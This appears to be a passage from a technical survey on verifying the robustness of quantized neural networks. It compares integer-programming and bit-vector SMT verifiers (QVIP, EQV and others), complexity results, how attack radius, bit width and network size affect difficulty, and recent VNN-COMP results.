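Little of QVIP's advantage comes from using more threads. It settled 1,142 of the 1,244 tasks with one thread and 1,162 with 28, while the bit-vector tool settled 640. Additional threads helped mainly with hard tasks. On the Fashion-MNIST network at radius 1, the 11 tasks that the bit-vector tool could not settle took 48 seconds with the additional threads instead of 993, but the 76 easier tasks took slightly longer.

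The choice of solver could matter more. All of these comparisons used Boolector. Henzinger and colleagues chose it because other SMT solvers, such as Z3, CVC4 and Yices, had performed much worse in Giacobbe and colleagues' tests, while Mistry and colleagues kept the older tool's solver. Replacing the SAT solver inside Boolector raised the number of settled images from 63 to 115 without any change to the encoding, so a better SAT solver could change the results again. Mistry and colleagues chose Gurobi after trying several MILP solvers on Collision Avoidance, which they later used as a benchmark, and they also adjusted Gurobi's settings. They used version 9.0.3, so the solvers on both sides of the comparison are now old.

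The tools also verified slightly different arithmetic, since QVIP rounds to the nearest integer and the formula in Henzinger et al. rounds down. The rounding difference should affect few images and cannot explain a gap of hundreds of tasks.

All the networks were small. The largest in Zhang and colleagues' comparison has 110 neurons after the input layer, and the largest MNIST networks in Mistry and colleagues' comparison have 522. Integer programming handled these networks better, but the results do not show how either method would perform on the much larger networks that devices run.

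### Newer solvers

In later work on integer programming, Huang and colleagues compared EQV only with QVIP, so their results do not update the comparison with bit-vector SMT.

The way a quantized network is encoded can affect a bit-vector solver's speed even when the result of the calculation stays the same. *Neural Model Checking* (2024), which uses quantized networks as proofs about hardware designs, relies on Bitwuzla, the successor to Boolector. Negative numbers slowed the solver considerably, so the encoding handles positive and negative weights separately. For the toy neuron h₁, it computes 9x₁ and 20x₂ as two nonnegative sums and then subtracts. It also replaces multiplications with shifts and additions. For example, it computes 9x₁ as 8x₁ + x₁, where 8x₁ is x₁ shifted left by three places.

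For binarized networks, a more fundamental change is to give the SAT solver a constraint for the whole neuron. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, extend a SAT solver with constraints of the form

y is true exactly when at least k of the conditions l₁, …, lₙ are true.

Suppose y is true exactly when at least k = 2 of n = 3 conditions are true. Once two conditions are true, the solver sets y to true. If y is true and one condition is false, the solver sets the other two to true. It makes these deductions by counting, whereas the usual translation into Boolean clauses can produce millions of variables and clauses for a few hundred neurons.

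The solver also writes a proof that a separate program can check. The solver produced certified answers for 99% of the queries with no counterexample, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. It was nine times as fast as certified methods based on ordinary clauses or on pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over 0-1 variables. While developing the proof checker, Yang and colleagues found and fixed a bug in their solver.

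These results support the idea that breaking a neuron's sum into clauses slows solving. They do not show that SAT solvers can now compete with Gurobi on multi-bit networks, because a six-bit neuron has 63 thresholds, compared with one for a one-bit neuron, and its inputs have many different weights. SAT solvers already had the advantage on one-bit networks in 2017.

### What each language can express

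Bit-vector formulas can describe individual bits directly. Suppose an attacker can change only the second-lowest bit of a pixel whose value is 10, or 001010 in binary. A bit-vector formula compares the old and new pixels after masking out that bit. An integer program can use the constraint x = 8 + 2b with a 0-1 variable b, which allows 8 and 10. An integer program can also split any number into bits and describe operations on them. For example, for bits a, b and c, c is the logical "and" of a and b if c ≤ a, c ≤ b and c ≥ a + b − 1. This encoding is exact but needs extra variables and constraints for every bit.

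Bit-vector logic also makes products of two variables easier to express because it has a multiplication operation. It can therefore encode the L2 limit on the input directly, although Henzinger and colleagues warn that limits other than L∞ may slow the solver.

Linear inequalities are the natural way to compare outputs, and most properties need nothing else. In their complexity proof, Henzinger and colleagues use a restricted bit-vector language with equality and bitwise operations but no inequalities. To express an inequality, they add an output neuron that extracts the sign bit of the relevant sum, and require this bit to be 0.

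Boolean formulas also allow an approximate model counter to estimate how many counterexamples exist, with a stated error and confidence. A feasibility check with Gurobi does not provide this estimate. Yang and colleagues' counter gave fully certified estimates for 86% of their counting queries, compared with 4% for the earlier method.

### When verification is harder than NP

Henzinger and colleagues suggested that their PSPACE-hardness result helps to explain why verifiers for quantized networks handle only small ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute that result to the bit-vector specification language, but their theorems show that the language alone is not enough:

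| Problem | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational network, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational network, general floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

The first row applies to a network that a device already stores as integers. A counterexample is then a short list of numbers with the same bit width as the weights. The problem stays in NP because one can check a counterexample quickly by running the network and evaluating the property, whether the property consists of inequalities or refers to individual bits.

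In the other two rows, the problem consists of a network with exact rational weights and a separate description of the arithmetic to use. The description gives the word width in binary, so a short description can specify very long words. For example, 1,048,576 has only 21 binary digits, but a word of that width has more than a million bits. A counterexample may then be exponentially longer than the problem, and the argument for membership in NP no longer works.

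The hardness proof uses such words to store truth tables. For the statement "for every a there is a b that differs from a", where a and b are each true or false, the proof uses two-bit words, with one bit for the case a = 0 and one for a = 1. The network always outputs 01 for a, and its input supplies a word for b. The property requires the two words to differ in every position, so b must be 10, which is the truth table for "b is the opposite of a". With 20 "for every" variables, each word needs 2²⁰ bits, one for each combination of their values. The bitwise operations check the statement for all combinations at once.

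Such words are very different from those in the 6-bit and 8-bit networks used in the experiments. Verifying those networks is NP-complete with either kind of specification, so the PSPACE result cannot explain why the bit-vector tools failed on them. Both integer programming and bit-vector solving can take exponential time in the worst case, and the complexity results do not show that either is faster.

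## Effects of encoding, network size, attack radius and bit width

The comparisons with bit-vector solvers do not show which integer encoding is faster, but Huang and colleagues compared QVIP with EQV directly on networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They used 100 MNIST images and a limit of 300 seconds per image. The table shows how many images each method left unresolved. "Plain ILP" means EQV's constraints alone, without neuron bounds or gradient search.

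| Hidden layers | Radius | QVIP | Plain ILP | Full EQV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 100 | 8 | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 of 100 | 12 | 98 | 31 | 17 |
| 1 of 100 | 16 | 96 | 57 | 15 |
| 2 of 100 | 4 | 100 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 of 100 | 8 | 100 | 77 | 32 |
| 2 of 100 | 12 | 100 | 98 | 73 |
| 2 of 100 | 16 | 100 | 98 | 73 |

On the smaller network at radius 4, QVIP took 39 seconds on average for the 70 images it settled, while the plain ILP settled all 100 in 3.3 seconds each. Huang and colleagues conclude that avoiding QVIP's piecewise constraints makes verification much faster. Tighter neuron bounds cannot explain the plain ILP's speed, because only QVIP uses interval analysis to tighten them.

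### The tools verified different networks

QVIP does not support PyTorch's scales and zero points, so the two tools had to run on different networks. These networks had the same layer sizes but different weights and arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues say the experiment "is only intended for reference".

QVIP's results differed sharply between two networks of the same shape, each with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier test on an 8-bit network, it settled all 95 cases at radius 10 in an average of 0.79 seconds. In the later comparison, it settled none of 100 cases at radius 8 within 300 seconds. The 28 threads QVIP used in the first test cannot account for such a large gap. Either the later network was far harder to verify or something else about the setup slowed the tool down.

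The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the encodings. It shows that a plain ILP can handle PyTorch's more complicated arithmetic on networks of this size. The columns for the plain ILP and full EQV can be compared with each other because both methods ran on the same networks. A fair test would be easy to set up because fixed-point arithmetic is a special case of arithmetic with scales and zero points. EQV's constraints could encode QVIP's networks, and Gurobi could solve both encodings with the same bounds and settings.

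### Attack radius

Zhang and colleagues tested QVIP on twelve MNIST networks, covering three architectures at four bit widths, with attack radii from 2 to 30. They allowed two hours per case and used up to 100 images for each network and radius, or up to 50 for the network with two hidden layers. The table gives the percentage of cases that QVIP settled for the two larger architectures.

| Hidden layers | Bits | r = 2 | r = 4 | r = 6 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 30 |
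|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 100 | 95.9 | 72.2 | 64.9 | 96.8 | 100 |
| 100 | 6 | 97 | 87.9 | 61 | 27.6 | 68.8 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.7 |
| 64 and 32 | 4 | 100 | 44.9 | 26 | 32.7 | 75 | 89.1 |
| 64 and 32 | 6 | 95.9 | 24.5 | 4 | 10.2 | 29.8 | 74.5 |
| 64 and 32 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
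| 64 and 32 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A larger attack radius can make a problem easier. On the 6-bit network with two hidden layers, QVIP settled 47 of 49 cases at radius 2, only 2 of 50 at radius 6, and 35 of 47 at radius 30. Zhang and colleagues found that most cases are robust at small radii and non-robust at large radii, and that the hardest cases are near the largest radius at which the network is still robust.

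On the toy network, linear bounds prove robustness up to radius 5, but at radii 6 and 7 the solver has to branch. Counterexamples first appear at radius 8, where they make up 2 of the 187 allowed inputs. At radius 10, 9 of the 273 allowed inputs are counterexamples, so a solver is likely to find one sooner.

The exact position of the peak is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues used different images at each radius. The difference between 2 of 50 cases settled at radius 6 and 5 of 49 at radius 10 could easily be due to chance. The average running times near the peak are also misleading because they include only settled cases. At radius 6, the average of 3,658 seconds comes from two cases.

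Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern with EQV and also placed the hardest cases near the maximum safe radius. This makes a single solved rate hard to interpret. A tool could look far better when tested only at radii 1 and 30 than when tested at radius 8. Comparing results at fixed fractions of each image's maximum safe radius would be more informative, but finding that radius requires solving the hardest cases first.

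### Bit width

Zhang and colleagues found that networks with more bits were easier to verify at most radii, even though QVIP's encoding can need 1,024 Booleans for a 10-bit neuron, compared with 16 for a 4-bit neuron. On the network with two hidden layers at radius 6, QVIP settled every case for the 10-bit version, taking 1.13 seconds on average, but settled 26% of cases for the 4-bit version and 4% for the 6-bit version.

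The most likely reason is that the networks differ in robustness. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each bit width, using quantization-aware training. The accuracies were almost the same, between 97.35% and 97.58% for the 100-neuron networks, but the versions with more bits were more robust overall. Those versions should therefore be hardest to verify at larger radii, and the results at radius 30 support this. On the 100-neuron network, the 8-bit version went from one of the easiest at radius 20 to the hardest at radius 30, where QVIP settled 62.1% of cases. The 4-bit version had become easy by radius 30, and QVIP settled every case. QVIP also settled 91.7% of cases for the 10-bit version at that radius, whereas this version should have been harder than the 8-bit one if the number of Booleans determined the difficulty.

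Rounding error may also contribute, since it loosens linear bounds most at low bit widths. The hidden layers in these networks store values from 0 to just under 4, in steps of 1/4 at 4 bits and 1/64 at 8 bits. For an output neuron with 100 inputs and weights of 1/8 or −1/8, errors of half a step in every input can add up to the following amounts:

| Bits | Half a step | Possible error in the sum |
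|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/8 | 1.56 |
| 6 | 1/32 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 1/128 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.02 |

At 8 or 10 bits, the relaxation is almost the same as for a network without rounding, so the solver mainly has to determine which neurons reach their clipping limits. At 4 bits, it may also have to work out many of the stored values.

QVIP settled more cases on the 4-bit networks than on the 6-bit versions at every radius in the table, although rounding error alone would make the 4-bit networks the hardest. The 4-bit networks are probably easier at large radii because they are less robust and have more counterexamples. A 4-bit neuron also has only 16 possible values to branch on, which may partly offset the looser relaxation.

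Mistry and colleagues' running times hardly changed with the number of bits. They appear to have converted the same trained networks to different formats, which would separate the effect of bit width from that of training better than Zhang and colleagues' experiment does. Their result suggests that bit width has little effect by itself and that much of the difference in QVIP's results comes from differences between the networks. It also suggests that, at least for their encoding, the looser relaxation at low bit widths matters less than the calculation above implies.

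In both studies, using more bits per number did not in itself slow down integer programming. Mistry and colleagues propose using this property to search for the smallest number format that keeps a network robust. Giacobbe and colleagues showed that robustness after training does not always improve with more bits, so the search would still have to check each format separately.

### Network size

Huang and colleagues also ran EQV with a limit of 30 minutes per image. The table shows the percentage of images left unresolved. For the convolutional networks, the number of hidden neurons refers to the layer before max pooling.

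| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 12 | r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 of 100 | 200 | 3 | 16 | 37 | 34 |
| 3 of 100 | 300 | 4 | 49 | 70 | 54 |
| 2 of 256 | 512 | 8 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| 2 of 512 | 1,024 | 11 | 82 | 92 | 78 |
| Convolutional, 2 filters | 392 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Convolutional, 4 filters | 784 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

For the largest dense network, the share of images EQV could resolve depended mostly on the attack radius. At radius 4, it proved 88% of the images robust and found counterexamples for 1%, leaving 11% unresolved. At radius 12, it proved 1% robust and found counterexamples for 7%, leaving 92% unresolved.

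The number of neurons is a poor predictor of difficulty. Three layers of 100 neurons were about as hard as two layers of 256, although the second network has almost three times as many weights. Looseness in the bounds accumulates from layer to layer. The convolutional network with 784 hidden neurons was the easiest overall at the larger radii, probably because each of its neurons has at most 16 inputs. It was even easier than the version with half as many filters, perhaps because it is less robust. At radius 16, EQV found counterexamples for 87% of images on the larger version and 78% on the smaller one.

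EQV's reported increase in scale also depends on how one counts neurons. Huang and colleagues write that EQV can handle networks more than twice as large as those in previous work. That ratio matches a comparison with QVIP's largest network if the 784 input pixels count as neurons, which gives 1,818 neurons for EQV and 894 for QVIP. On the same count, Mistry and colleagues had already verified networks with 1,306 neurons, including two hidden layers of 256.

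Mistry and colleagues' MILP settled all of their MNIST problems within an hour using eight threads, whereas EQV left 72% of images unresolved at radius 12 on a network with the same layer sizes. Mistry and colleagues tested one of their two networks of this size at a radius of 0.05, which is about 13 steps on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 255. The tests differed in more than the encoding, so the better result may not show that their encoding is much stronger. Their format stored inputs in steps of 1/32, or about eight pixel steps, so each pixel could take only a few values within that radius. The weights and time limits also differed, and many of their problems may have had counterexamples that were easy to find.

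### More time and more threads

Raising EQV's time limit from 5 to 30 minutes reduced the number of unresolved cases from 962 to 746 of the 2,800 cases across all seven networks and four radii. At radius 12, the number fell from 73 to 37 for the network with two layers of 100 neurons, but stayed at 92 for the one with two layers of 512. Huang and colleagues describe the overall gain as marginal.

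Running the ILP on 20 parallel threads, with or without neuron bounds, gained less than 10%. Each additional neuron the solver has to branch on can double the size of the proof search. Even a perfect twentyfold speedup would then allow only about four more such neurons, since 2⁴ is 16. In practice the speedup is smaller, because the threads may duplicate work or wait for each other.

Extra threads helped more in Mistry and colleagues' tests. With eight threads, their solver ran 4.5 times as fast on average on a network with ten layers of ten neurons, and 2.7 times as fast on one with two layers of 256 neurons. On their smallest network, the improvement was about 36%. A problem that would take years with one thread would still exceed the time limit at these speeds.

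### Quantized networks in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

EQV's results are from 2024 and may not represent the current limit for quantized networks. Several later papers address other topics, including faults in stored weights (*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, 2025) and computational complexity (Alsmann and colleagues). VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, also provides little evidence about networks with several bits per number.

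*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition benchmark with three binarized networks that recognise traffic signs. The networks have about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, so even the smallest is larger than EQV's largest network, which has about 670,000. The benchmark has 45 cases, with radii from 1 to 15 and a time limit of 480 seconds per case. Two of the networks also contain real-valued batch-normalization parameters. The overview does not list any of its 25 benchmarks as using multi-bit integer arithmetic.

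Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the traffic-sign networks returned in 2026. The organisers asked tools to verify these networks, which may be more than the tools can settle. Even a complete result would provide little evidence about 8-bit networks, because a binarized neuron has a single threshold and needs no encoding of rescaling or rounding.

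### Real-valued networks

Complete verifiers for real-valued networks now work at a larger scale. The winner of both competitions, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound as Gurobi does, but branches directly on whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. For each branch, it computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and tightens them by gradient ascent, rather than solving a linear program. It also uses mixed-integer programming, but only for smaller networks.

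Ladner and colleagues include results for α,β-CROWN on six convolutional networks that classify colour photographs. It had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 cases and timed out on 4.99% of them. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the results were:

| Network | Radius, in pixel steps | Accuracy | Proven robust and correct | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
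| Wide CNN-7 | 2 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 8 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At radius 8, EQV left 82% of images unresolved on its largest dense network, despite a longer time limit. However, the CIFAR-10 networks had been trained specifically to be easy to certify, which considerably reduced their accuracy. The EQV networks had ordinary training, so the comparison combines the effects of quantization, training, architecture and solver.

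Huang and colleagues made a closer comparison by checking four of their networks before and after quantization. More cases remained unresolved for the quantized versions, which suggests that quantization makes verification harder in practice. Quantization also made the networks less robust to attacks at small radii but more robust at large radii.

Parameter counts can also make real-valued verifiers look more capable than they are. The largest network in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but its 18 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A one-pixel problem on this network may be easier than a problem on a small MNIST network in which every pixel can change. The competition benchmark closest in size to EQV's largest network uses networks with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons. Its MNIST versions have slightly fewer parameters, about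 575,000, and the time limit averages only 30 seconds per case.

General verifiers may be able to do some of the verification of quantized networks. PyRAT, which came third in both years, supports the floor function, which can express rounding to the nearest integer with ties rounded up as floor(x + 0.5). Specialised tools also take less effort to develop than they did. In two months, a team at Stony Brook University used the AI coding tool Claude Code to write Vibecheck, which came second in 2026.

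A GPU verifier for integer layers could first branch on the clipping limits and allow half a unit of error for each rounding step. This would often be precise enough at 8 bits or more. At 4 bits, the accumulated rounding error can be large compared with the difference between two outputs, so the verifier would also have to branch on the stored integers or pass the remaining cases to an ILP solver.
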